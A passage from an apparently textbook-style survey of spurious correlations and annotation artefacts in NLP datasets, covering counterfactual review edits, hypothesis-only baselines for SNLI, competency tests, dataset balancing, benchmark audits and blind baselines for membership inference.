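Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to write similar sentences instead of searching for them. Mechanical Turk workers received labeled film reviews and had to edit each negative review to make it positive, or the reverse. Each edited review had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. An edit took about five minutes in pilot tests, and workers received $0.65 for each.

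Some edits swapped one opinion for another, so that a "captivating" thriller became "mind numbing". Others changed a rating from 3 stars to 8 or put praise in quotation marks to suggest sarcasm. When two people edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by about 25% on average, so there was rarely one obvious set of words to change.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a linear support vector machine that uses TF-IDF word counts and of BERT:

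| Training reviews | Word counts, original test | Word counts, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| About 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

A word-count classifier trained on original reviews does no better than guessing on edited ones. Training on eleven times as many original reviews raises its accuracy on edited reviews by only 10 points, while adding the 1,707 edited reviews to the training set raises it by 36. On the original test, the classifier trained on both kinds of review scores 1.4 points lower than one trained on the same total number of original reviews.

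An edited review is a severe test because every word the editor left alone still leans towards the old label. In effect, the review belongs to the minority group for all those words at once. Spurious words account for only part of the drop to 51%, because a classifier that ignores word order and punctuation also misses sarcastic quotation marks and qualifications, however sensible its weights are.

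The combined training set works because it cancels the weight of words like *horror* but not of words like *terrible*. Suppose *horror* occurs in 3 positive and 12 negative reviews. Naive Bayes, counting documents and adding 1 to each count, gives it a weight of ln (4/13) = −1.18. The editors have no reason to remove a film's genre, so each of the 15 reviews gets a copy that contains *horror* and has the opposite label. The counts become 15 and 15, and the weight becomes zero. If *terrible* starts with the same counts, the editors delete it when they make the 12 negative reviews positive, but can keep it when they make the 3 positive ones negative. If they do, its counts become 3 and 15, and its weight strengthens to ln (4/16) = −1.39.

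Kaushik and colleagues found that, in models trained on either set alone, *horror* and *script* were among the strongest negative words and *romantic*, *will* and *my* among the strongest positive ones. In the combined set, these words no longer predicted sentiment.

But the editing introduced artefacts of its own. A word-count classifier could tell edited reviews from original ones 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

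### Why genre gets a weight at all

If a review's opinion words fully determine its label, a classifier with enough data should not need genre. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the classifier uses genre anyway because it measures the opinion imperfectly.

In a simple example, sentiment and genre are numerical features, each with variance 2 and with a correlation of 0.5, and the target score depends only on sentiment. Linear regression on the exact values gives sentiment a weight of 1 and genre a weight of 0. If sentiment is measured with random error of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, even with unlimited data. Genre now helps because it carries some information about sentiment that the measurement missed. A bag of words also measures sentiment with error, because it cannot represent "not bad" or sarcasm.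 Editing removes the correlation between genre and label, so genre no longer helps predict the label.

The theory predicts that damaging the opinion words will make a classifier rely more on the rest of the text. Kaushik and colleagues tested this with a word-count classifier that was 87.8% accurate on film reviews and 79.9% accurate on Yelp reviews of businesses. When they substituted random words for the passages that people had marked as evidence of sentiment, accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and about 29 on Yelp. When they replaced the other passages instead, accuracy fell by about 10 points on film reviews but rose by 1.5 on Yelp. The other passages therefore helped the classifier on film reviews and slightly hindered it on Yelp reviews.

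### Replacing opinion words automatically

A second paper, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020), uses matching to find pairs of nearly identical contexts with opposite labels, such as "this was an amazing book" and "this was a boring book". In the film reviews, this identified 32 opinion words, and annotators accepted 27 of them. A program then replaced such words with their antonyms throughout the training reviews and reversed the labels.

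On the reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had collected, a bag-of-words logistic regression had these accuracies:

| Added to the training reviews | Original test | Edited test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Antonym edits, words found automatically | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Antonym edits, 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Human edits | 81.8% | 86.9% |

Using a list of 282 words gives nearly the same accuracy on the edited test as using 1,707 human edits, but it lowers accuracy more on the original reviews. The list takes much less work to make, and the gains level off after about 100 words.

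In this sample, reviewers who wrote "film" tended to be more favourable than those who wrote "movie", so the classifier initially gave *movie* a weight of −0.236. *Good* had a weight of only +0.231, so the two words summed to −0.005 in "Really good movie", which the classifier labelled negative. After training with the antonym edits, *good* had a weight of +0.714 and *movie* +0.028, which sum to +0.742. The weight of *free*, which occurred in many complaints about free e-books, rose only from −1.41 to −0.92.

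Changing the L2 penalty across a 10,000-fold range of strengths made little difference on the edited film reviews. Accuracy stayed between 57.8% and 61.7%, and was lowest with the strongest penalty. On edited Kindle reviews, the strongest penalty gave 40.8% accuracy, well below guessing. It also lowered accuracy on original reviews, but by less. This is consistent with Bombari and Mondelli's finding that a penalty can shift weight towards a spurious feature.

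### Whether the gain carries to other domains

Training on edited film reviews also made word-count classifiers more accurate on other kinds of text. Kaushik and colleagues found that replacing half of about 3,400 original training reviews with edited ones raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.1% on Amazon reviews, from 61.2% to 66.5% on tweets and from 81.8% to 87.6% on Yelp reviews. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) also reports better results outside the training domain, but mixed results inside it.

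With stronger models, the advantage is less clear. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, trained RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, on the same film reviews:

| Added to the training reviews | Short film-review excerpts | Tweets | Yelp | Food reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.4% | 73.0% | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| Human edits | 88.7% | 80.7% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Random word changes | 89.7% | 81.2% | 95.3% | 95.4% |

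The random changes swapped, inserted and deleted words or substituted synonyms, but did not change the labels. Training on them gave slightly better results than training on the human edits on all four kinds of text, which suggests that much of the gain came from more varied training examples. The human edits gave better results only on edited reviews (95.5% against 93.7%).

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain that editing can do harm because it removes the weight of any word that editors leave alone, even a meaningful one. If editors always flipped a review's sentiment by changing adjectives and left *yawned* in place, *yawned* would lose its weight just as *horror* does. In a simplified linear model, Joshi and He prove that training on edited data gives a larger error than training without it if the edits cover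 less than about 77% of the genuine signal, measured by its squared strength.

Their experiments with sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, fit this account. Edited data improved results on other text only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. On the same task, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that edited data had no advantage over an equal number of ordinary examples. Judging sentence pairs depends on many kinds of evidence, including numbers, actions and negation, so incomplete editing may do more damage there than in film reviews.

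In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edit in the opposite way, removing a suspected pattern while keeping the meaning that determines the label, then checking whether the model's prediction changes. This separates patterns the model uses from those that only exist in the data. A language model proposes the patterns, and a statistical test discards those unrelated to the label. For sentiment in film reviews, they found no pattern that the neural classifiers exploited, and training against the suspected patterns did not help. A pattern must occur often enough to pass the statistical test, so the method could miss a name that appears in only a few sentences.

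### Reviews reduced to stop words

Editing and matching both look for particular words that matter. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, instead deleted everything except stop words such as *and*, *of* and *the*, and shuffled what remained. They then trained and tested BERT on these lists. They also tried a simple score, equivalent to naive Bayes with a vocabulary of stop words. Both classes were the same size, so guessing gives 50%:

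| | BERT, complete text | BERT, shuffled stop words | Stop-word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 94.2% | 68.7% | 64.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
| Stanford film-review excerpts | 92.4% | 60.3% | 62.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 97.6% | 77.3% | 70.4% |
| Emotion in tweets | 98.4% | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 66.9% | 63.1% | 57.5% |

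Some of this signal is legitimate. The list of stop words includes *no*, *not* and *very*, which can help to express an opinion even when word order is lost. The number of remaining words also roughly indicates the text's length, which may differ between the classes. But the results are hard to attribute to one or two words. If 100 stop words in a long review each had a weight of +0.02, they would add +2.0 to its score, enough to outweigh a strongly negative adjective. Deleting the words with the largest weights would barely reduce this signal.

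A classifier that can use stop words may not rely on them when it has the full text. To test this, Liusie and colleagues trained models on complete IMDb reviews and tested them on shuffled stop words. BERT classified 57.7% of IMDb reviews and 50.0% of tweets correctly. A network with the same design but no prior training on other text scored 60.0% and 50.5%, so the stop-word patterns in IMDb reviews did not help classify tweets.

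When this second network classified complete tweets, however, its predictions still tended to follow the stop-word patterns it had learned from IMDb, and its accuracy was only 59.1%. BERT's predictions followed these patterns only mildly, and its accuracy was 71.2%. Prior training has many other advantages, so the stop words may account for only part of that difference.

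## Sentence pairs: words left by the annotators

Several large datasets contain sentences that people were paid to write to fit a given label, and the writers' habits became clues to the label. Film reviewers, by contrast, choose their own words, and nobody tells them whether to write a positive or negative review.

The best-known cases come from natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence bears on another. Given a first sentence, the premise, a system has to say whether a second one, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, contains about 550,000 such pairs. Its makers took photo captions as premises, showed them to crowd workers, and asked for one new hypothesis per label. The instructions included an example for the premise "Two dogs are running through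 a field":

| Label | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

The three labels are about equally common, and the label depends on the premise as well as the hypothesis. "There are animals outdoors" would be neutral if the premise described a woman reading in a library. A program given only the hypothesis should therefore be right about a third of the time, or slightly more if some hypotheses are implausible under any premise.

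### Answering without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, a ready-made classifier that treats text as a bag of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On two test sets from MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises also come from fiction, letters and telephone speech, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Researchers call a test that withholds part of the required input a partial-input baseline, and they call the patterns it exploits annotation artefacts, meaning dataset artefacts that the annotators introduced.

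Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). It reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI and beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people were asked to write the hypotheses. In five other datasets, people had only judged existing pairs, and on three of these the network did no better than guessing the most common label.

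Poliak and colleagues also listed the words that most strongly predict each SNLI label. For each word, the table gives the share of its occurrences that carry the label and, in brackets, the number of occurrences:

| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| instrument, 90% (20) | tall, 93% (44) | sleeping, 88% (108) |
| touching, 83% (12) | competition, 88% (24) | nobody, 100% (52) |
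| least, 90% (10) | because, 83% (23) | alone, 90% (50) |
| humans, 88% (8) | birthday, 85% (20) | cat, 84% (49) |

Most of these words suggest how the writers worked. An easy way to write something certainly true is to be vaguer than the caption, so a guitar becomes an instrument and three people become "at least" two. A neutral sentence needs a detail that the caption doesn't settle, such as someone's height or the reason for an action. Writers could contradict a caption about an activity by saying that the person is asleep, and many captions describe dogs, which they could replace with cats. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions prompted some of this, because the example above changes dogs to "animals", puts them "outdoors" and adds a purpose ("to catch a stick").

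Some of the rarer words in the table could be there partly by chance. If a word is equally likely to appear with each of three labels, the probability that at least seven of its eight occurrences carry one particular label is 0.26%. That is small for a word chosen in advance, but the table shows the most extreme words from a large vocabulary. Chance is not a plausible explanation for "nobody", since all 52 of its occurrences carry the same label.

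Single words explain only part of the 67% accuracy. None of the top five contradiction words in Gururangan and colleagues' ranking appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions. Hypothesis length is also a clue. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

A partial-input baseline can also succeed for reasons that are not artefacts. One of the ten datasets contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and Poliak and colleagues point out that anyone who knows what the words mean can judge these without a premise. The success on another dataset does come from a defect in the data. A program had replaced words automatically and left many false hypotheses ungrammatical, so the network could apparently go by the grammar.

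### Easy and hard examples

To test whether classifiers still rely on artefacts when they see both sentences, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three leading models at the time was right on 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones.

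They conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts and that most of their success comes from the easy examples. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because two thirds of the test set is easy, so even a model that ignored artefacts would get about two thirds of its correct answers from easy examples. The 21-point gap in accuracy between easy and hard examples is better evidence, although the hard examples may also be more difficult in other ways. The model still scored 72.7%, far above guessing, on examples where the hypothesis alone had misled fastText, so it was also using the premise.

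Training only on hard examples can reverse an artefact. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels. Removal also discards examples that teach useful facts, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues therefore favour balancing the artefacts across labels over eliminating them.

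The link between negation and contradiction comes from how people wrote these sentences. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, notes that the link does not hold in text written under more natural conditions. A model that has learned it from crowd workers' sentences will therefore apply it to other text where it no longer helps.

### Arguments and the word "not"

SNLI is so large that chance plays little part in its most frequent clues. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, examined a much smaller dataset, with 1,210 training examples. Each example has a claim, a reason for it and two linking assumptions, called warrants. The system has to choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose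 not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines redirect to Google.

BERT's best run scored 77%, only three points below the average for people without training. That was surprising, because the examples depend on knowledge that the dataset doesn't supply. Niven and Kao looked for words that occurred in just one of the two warrants and found that the strongest clue was "not":

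| | Examples with "not" in only one warrant | Of these, the warrant with "not" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 66% | 65% |
| Validation | 44% | 62% |
| Test | 77% | 52% |

In the roughly 800 training examples where only one warrant contained "not", that warrant was correct 65% of the time. This is 8.5 standard errors from an even split, so it is not luck. But the clue nearly disappears in the test set. A program that chose the warrant with "not" in such cases and guessed otherwise would be right on 60% of all training examples but only 51.5% of test examples, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's 77%. The data contained many other clues, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not". BERT also relied less on "not" than two simpler models did.

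The better evidence comes from withholding the claim and the reason. BERT's best run still scored 71% with only the warrants. Niven and Kao attribute the remaining six points to clues in the reasons and claims, based on the sum of the gains from adding each separately to the warrants. They calculated those gains from the best of 20 runs in each condition. BERT's average score fell when only the reason or only the claim was added, so the breakdown is rough.

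In this dataset, the reason would support the opposite claim if the wrong warrant were true. Niven and Kao therefore added a copy of each example with the claim negated and the right answer switched. A model that uses only the warrants picks the same one in both versions, so it must score about 50%. BERT, trained on the original examples and tested on these pairs with the full text available, averaged 50.4% and never exceeded 53.3%. With that training set, BERT therefore showed little or no understanding of the arguments.

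The paper that introduced the dataset, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), had come close to the same discovery. When mirrored examples were added to the training set, the models did no better than guessing. The paper took this as evidence that the task could not be solved from words and phrases alone, but without the mirrored examples, BERT later solved much of the task that way.

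### Writers who reject some sentences

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict standard, and a test for it, for deciding when a word is so unevenly split between labels that a dataset's makers should worry. In a competency problem, no single word gives any information about the label; only combinations of words do. If there are two labels, each word appears equally often with both.

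They then model what happens when people collect data for such a problem. Imagine a writer who thinks of sentences at random from an unbiased source. Whenever a certain word comes up with label 0, the writer discards the sentence with probability r and thinks of another. Of the sentences with the word, half start with label 1, and all of these survive. The other half start with label 0, and a fraction 1 − r of these survive. The share of surviving sentences with label 1 is therefore

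p = ½ / [½ + ½(1 − r)] = 1 / (2 − r)

If the writer never rejects the combination, p is 0.5. It rises to 0.526 when r = 0.1, to 0.667 when r = 0.5, and to 1 when the writer always rejects the combination. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the outcome resembles the biases in existing datasets, not that people really write like this.

In a sample with n occurrences of the word, the observed share varies around p with variance

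p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / [(2 − r)² n]

The formula printed in the paper squares the whole fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)², which appears to be a slip. With r = 0 it would make the standard deviation half of what it should be. The test itself uses the ordinary formula:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n]

Here p̂ is the observed share and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for SNLI's three. The statistic accounts for the number of occurrences, like the z-score that Monroe and colleagues used for political speeches, so rare words do not automatically top the list.

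Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at a significance level of 0.01, Bonferroni-corrected for the number of words, so a word needed a z-score of about 4.96 to pass. Far more words passed than earlier lists of telltale words had included. "For" and "to" gave the strongest results for neutral, and "there" gave the strongest for entailment. These words lean only slightly towards their labels, but they are so common that the lean is very unlikely to be due to chance.

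Words' slight leans toward a label also affected trained models. Gardner and colleagues gave a neural network trained on SNLI one word at a time, with nothing else in either sentence, and recorded the probability it assigned to each label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The label's probability was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. They caution that a one-word input is very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the word in a sentence.

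### What the test can and cannot detect

Take a two-label dataset with as many words as SNLI, and a writer who rejects one combination in ten. The word's expected share is 0.526, so

z = (0.526 − 0.5) / (0.5/√n) ≈ 0.0526 √n

This reaches 4.96 when n is about 8,900. Even then, the word passes only about half the time, because the observed share falls below 0.526 as often as above it. A 90% chance of passing requires about 14,000 occurrences.

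A chance word behaves very differently as the data grow:

| Occurrences of the word | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical deviation from 0.5 by luck | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0016 |
| Deviation caused by r = 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Expected z when r = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 16.6 |

When a word occurs 100 times, chance typically skews its label distribution more than the writers' bias does, and nobody could tell the two apart. At 100,000 occurrences, chance has little effect and the bias is obvious. More data from the same writers therefore removes chance associations and makes artefacts easier to find, but doesn't weaken them. Gardner and colleagues found many fewer artefacts in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole dataset, which they took as confirmation that larger datasets are more likely to have artefacts. This is true under their definition,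 which counts a word as an artefact only if its association with a label is statistically significant, but the writers' habits were no better in the smaller sample.

At the other extreme, the test cannot detect rare words, so it is least useful in small samples, where single words do the most harm. A word that appears with only one label has p̂ = 1, and with two labels its z is √n. It needs 25 occurrences to reach the threshold of 4.96, or 22 if we calculate the probability exactly instead of using the normal approximation. With SNLI's three labels, 13 or 14 are enough. In the 40-document sample, which has 7,200 words, the threshold would be about 4.69, but a word that appeared once in every document of class A and never in class B would have a z of only 4.47. No one-class word that appears at most once per document could pass, although such words dominate the classifier.

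Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, applied the test to about 5,000 statements that experts had marked as plausible or implausible. They found 83 artefacts among 3,852 words, which they describe as relatively few. The size of the dataset may be part of the reason. About 78% of the statements are implausible, so a word that occurred only in implausible ones would need some 75 occurrences to count as an artefact. They also left out every word with fewer than 20 occurrences as not statistically significant. This cutoff is too strict for the rarer label, because a word that occurred nine times, always in plausible statements, would be significant by an exact calculation.

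Gardner and colleagues also count a word each time it appears, even within one example. This matters little in SNLI's short sentences, but in longer texts, a single document that repeats a name many times could make that name look like an artefact.

### Editing, filtering and hiring more writers

Gardner and colleagues use the same model to study a remedy in which editors take random examples from a biased dataset, change a few words and relabel the results. Under strong independence assumptions, they show that the edited examples will be free of a word's bias only if the original data were unbiased, the editors flip the label half the time, or the editors always add the word where it is missing and remove it where it is present. The last option makes no sense for real sentences, so Gardner and colleagues recommend flipping the label about half the time.

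They checked this on two sets of edited data. In a collection of yes/no questions, for a typical word, there was a 43% chance that the edit had changed the label, and the edited questions had lost nearly all the biases of the originals. In film reviews, where editors had always reversed the label, the edited reviews had as many words skewed toward one label as the originals. Words that the editors left alone, such as "horror" in the reviews that crowd workers rewrote, were still skewed, but toward the opposite label.

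Filtering the examples can also reduce these biases. Gardner and colleagues reran their test on SNLI examples that another research group had classed as ambiguous based on a model's behaviour during training. These examples contained many fewer lopsided words than a random sample of the same size, and models trained on them generalised better. Hiring more writers should help if their habits differ, because the biases then tend to average out. It won't help with habits they share, such as those picked up from the same instructions.

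### Whether "amazing" is spurious

"Amazing" in a film review is as suspect as "Spielberg" by the competency standard, and Gardner and colleagues accept this. They say that a program meant to sort reviews accurately does well to use the word. But they consider it misleading in a test of whether a machine understands language, because "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and a competent reader would never judge by that word alone.

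In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that this merges two questions: whether a word predicts the label, and whether changing the word would change the label. Suppose reviews of pizza are positive 70% of the time and reviews of sushi 30% of the time. "Pizza" then predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" doesn't change the sentiment. This is the same replacement test that identified "Spielberg" as a shortcut.

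A word can also meet Gardner and colleagues' standard even though changing it would reverse a review's meaning. Suppose half of all positive reviews say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while negative reviews are split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Each of the four words then appears equally often in both classes, so all four meet the standard. Real reviews are unlikely to be so balanced. If 90% of both positive and negative reviews avoid negation, 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" will be positive, even if the annotators did nothing wrong.

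Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will fail the competency standard in realistic data, so failing it is necessary but not sufficient for a correlation to be spurious in the causal sense. The words worth removing predict the label even though changing them would not affect it, and finding them takes knowledge of the task. The correlation for "pizza" is also more fragile than the one for "amazing", since it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint.

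Eisenstein admits that neither approach explains why so many researchers object to "not" as a clue to contradiction. Changing "not" often changes the label, just as changing an adjective does. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) address this by asking whether removing a word would probably change the label, and whether adding it to an example with a different label would probably produce the original label. For a director's name, both answers are no, so a model should ignore it. For "not", the first answer is often yes and the second is no, so a model needs the word but must use it together with the rest of the sentence.

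How well a remedy works depends on whether the word is irrelevant or necessary. According to Joshi and colleagues, balancing the data makes an irrelevant word independent of the label, as it should be, and a model can then perform equally well with or without it. Balancing does not equalize performance for a necessary word, and removing the word from the model's internal representation does significant damage.

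Reliance on necessary words is also harder to test. Joshi and colleagues examined a model that tended to answer "entailment" when the two sentences shared most of their words. It was right on 56.2% of specially written pairs with complete overlap but no entailment, compared with 93.6% of ordinary MultiNLI pairs with high overlap and no entailment. The special pairs also contain constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so the lower score doesn't measure reliance on overlap alone.

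### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept for the sake of argument that every single-word correlation is spurious, and ask where that leads. Their first example is a training set of four reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

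Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced for single words. A model can still memorise the pairs. It will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it has no basis for judging "good" on its own. Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding each of the four pairs again with the opposite label, such as "very good" labelled negative, which would leave nothing to learn. The researchers ask whether some level of balancing between single words and every combination would remove all the spurious correlations and keep the meaning.

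A bag-of-words classifier cannot learn to separate two classes if every word occurs equally often in both. Naive Bayes gives each word a weight of about zero. Logistic regression starts from zero weights and a predicted probability of 0.5, and it stays there because the updates from positive and negative documents cancel exactly for every word. A classifier that adds up one weight per word can only use correlations of the kind that Gardner and colleagues call spurious. Their standard suits a benchmark of understanding, but a spam filter of this type could not work under it.

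Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance is desirable. People rely on default assumptions when a text leaves things out, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a dataset balanced against all such assumptions would keep a model from learning them. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they see good reason to keep models from learning as defaults. They also describe balancing as an arms race, in which dataset makers filter out whatever current models find easy and larger models then solve what remains. On HellaSwag, a filtered dataset about everyday situations, accuracy rose from 47% to 93% within a year or two.

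Instead, they recommend training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, fewer large training sets, and models that can decline to answer. They give the example "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. A neural sentiment classifier called it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three interpretation methods all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the most influential words.

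These arguments count against complete balancing, but most people who filter or edit data are attempting less than that. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that partial balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, as it did with the filtered SNLI examples. The remaining disagreement is largely about what balancing is for. Balancing a test set makes it harder to score well without understanding, while balancing a training set also removes information that may be useful in practice.

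### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Checks for annotation artefacts have since spread to the benchmarks used for large language models. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions about common misconceptions. Its makers had replaced the original multiple-choice version in 2025, after other researchers showed that test-taking tricks could beat it. The new version pairs each question with one true and one false answer. Namjoo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to six features of the answers, covering negation, hedging, length and variety of wording, without the questions. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. Without the count of negation words, the AUC fell to 0.641.

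Negation is a reasonable clue here because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often that something does not happen. Relying on this clue becomes a problem when people treat the score as a general measure of truthfulness.

The same six features gave these AUCs on other datasets:

| Dataset | AUC |
|---|---|
| HaluEval QA (invented answers) | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (invented medical answers) | 0.821 |
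| MultiNLI | 0.641 |
| SNLI | 0.591 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.525 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. A language model generated that dataset, so human writers are not the only source of such artefacts. Another benchmark copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA and has the same flaw. An audit can find only what its features represent. The six features used here give a modest figure for SNLI, where a bag of words reaches 67% accuracy, because they register negation and hedging but not other words, such as "sleeping" or "cat".

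To repair TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that most reinforced the pattern and refitted the classifier, then put back any pairs that did no harm. This left 476 of 790 pairs and an AUC of 0.528. They then trained nine classifiers, built on existing language models, on both the full set and the cleaned one. As with the film reviews, the benefit appeared where the old pattern was misleading. On 131 new questions whose false answers had the style of TruthfulQA's true ones, five of the nine did significantly better after training on the cleaned set. The version built on Llama-3.2-3B improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, still worse than guessing. On another 131 questions with naturally written answers, none of the nine changed significantly.

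*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that designers of benchmarks with questions about images and videos fit a model to the text of the test questions, using cross-validation, before release. The usual check is to hide the image or video and see whether an existing model can still answer, but this misses patterns specific to the benchmark, which a model would learn only by training on it.

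The same consideration applies to *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures. Two large language models given only its hypotheses had F1 scores between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts. The result is encouraging, but a low F1 can have another cause. With three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer is right a third of the time but has an average F1 of 16.7%. And if the models were not trained on SEA-NLI's hypotheses, they could not have learned the writers' habits from them. Gururangan and colleagues' fastText classifier could find such habits in SNLI because it was trained on SNLI's hypotheses.

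Most audits still look at one part of the input. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), a study of how fact-checking datasets construct their "not enough information" examples, notes that earlier work has mostly examined artefacts in the claims or hypotheses. Namjoo and colleagues warn that an audit of the answers alone can miss patterns that appear only when the whole input is present. In SNLI, for example, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis cannot detect this overlap, however many examples it trains on.

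## Membership inference: years that predict the label

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. A novelist might use it to check whether a company trained its model on her books, and a researcher might use it to check whether a model was trained on the questions in a benchmark. Few companies publish their training data, so the answer has to come from the model's behaviour. Researchers call texts from the training data members and all other texts non-members, and they call a method for telling them apart an attack. Testing an attack requires texts already labelled as members or non-members. In the best-known test sets, the year a text was written determines its label, so a bag-of-words classifier can predict the label without access to the model.

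### Old texts and new ones

Ideally, a researcher would split a collection at random, train a model on one half and test whether the attack can tell the halves apart. But training a large language model just for this costs too much, and developers rarely publish a held-out set from the same source as their training data. Researchers therefore often build test sets after a model's release, taking members from sources the model very probably trained on and non-members from text that appeared after training ended.

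WikiMIA, a set of excerpts from Wikipedia pages about events, takes its members from before 2017 and its non-members from after the start of 2023. This makes the labels fairly reliable for any model trained in between. It also makes every member at least six years older than every non-member, and pages about events usually give dates.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well a program can identify members from the text alone. They measure the share of members an attack identifies (the true positive rate) at a fixed share of non-members wrongly flagged (the false positive rate). On WikiMIA, at a false positive rate of 5%, random guessing would identify 5% of members, and the best published attack identified 43.2%. A rule that labels a text a member if the latest date in it is before 2023 identified 52.3%, and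 a bag-of-words classifier identified 94.7%.

Das and colleagues point out that some combination of words will always separate the members from the non-members in a sample, if only because each member's complete text is such a combination. They therefore trained the classifier on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest, using ten-fold cross-validation for small sets. Testing on held-out texts removes the advantage gained from words that separate the training texts by chance, but not the advantage gained from artefacts, so any remaining success reflects a real difference between the two groups.

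### Deciding from a single phrase

Das and colleagues also used a greedy rule that relies on a single telltale word or phrase in each text. They listed every sequence of one to five words, calculated the shares of members and non-members that contain each one, and picked the sequence with the highest ratio of member share to non-member share. They repeated this step to select more sequences, then labeled a new text a member if it contained any of them.

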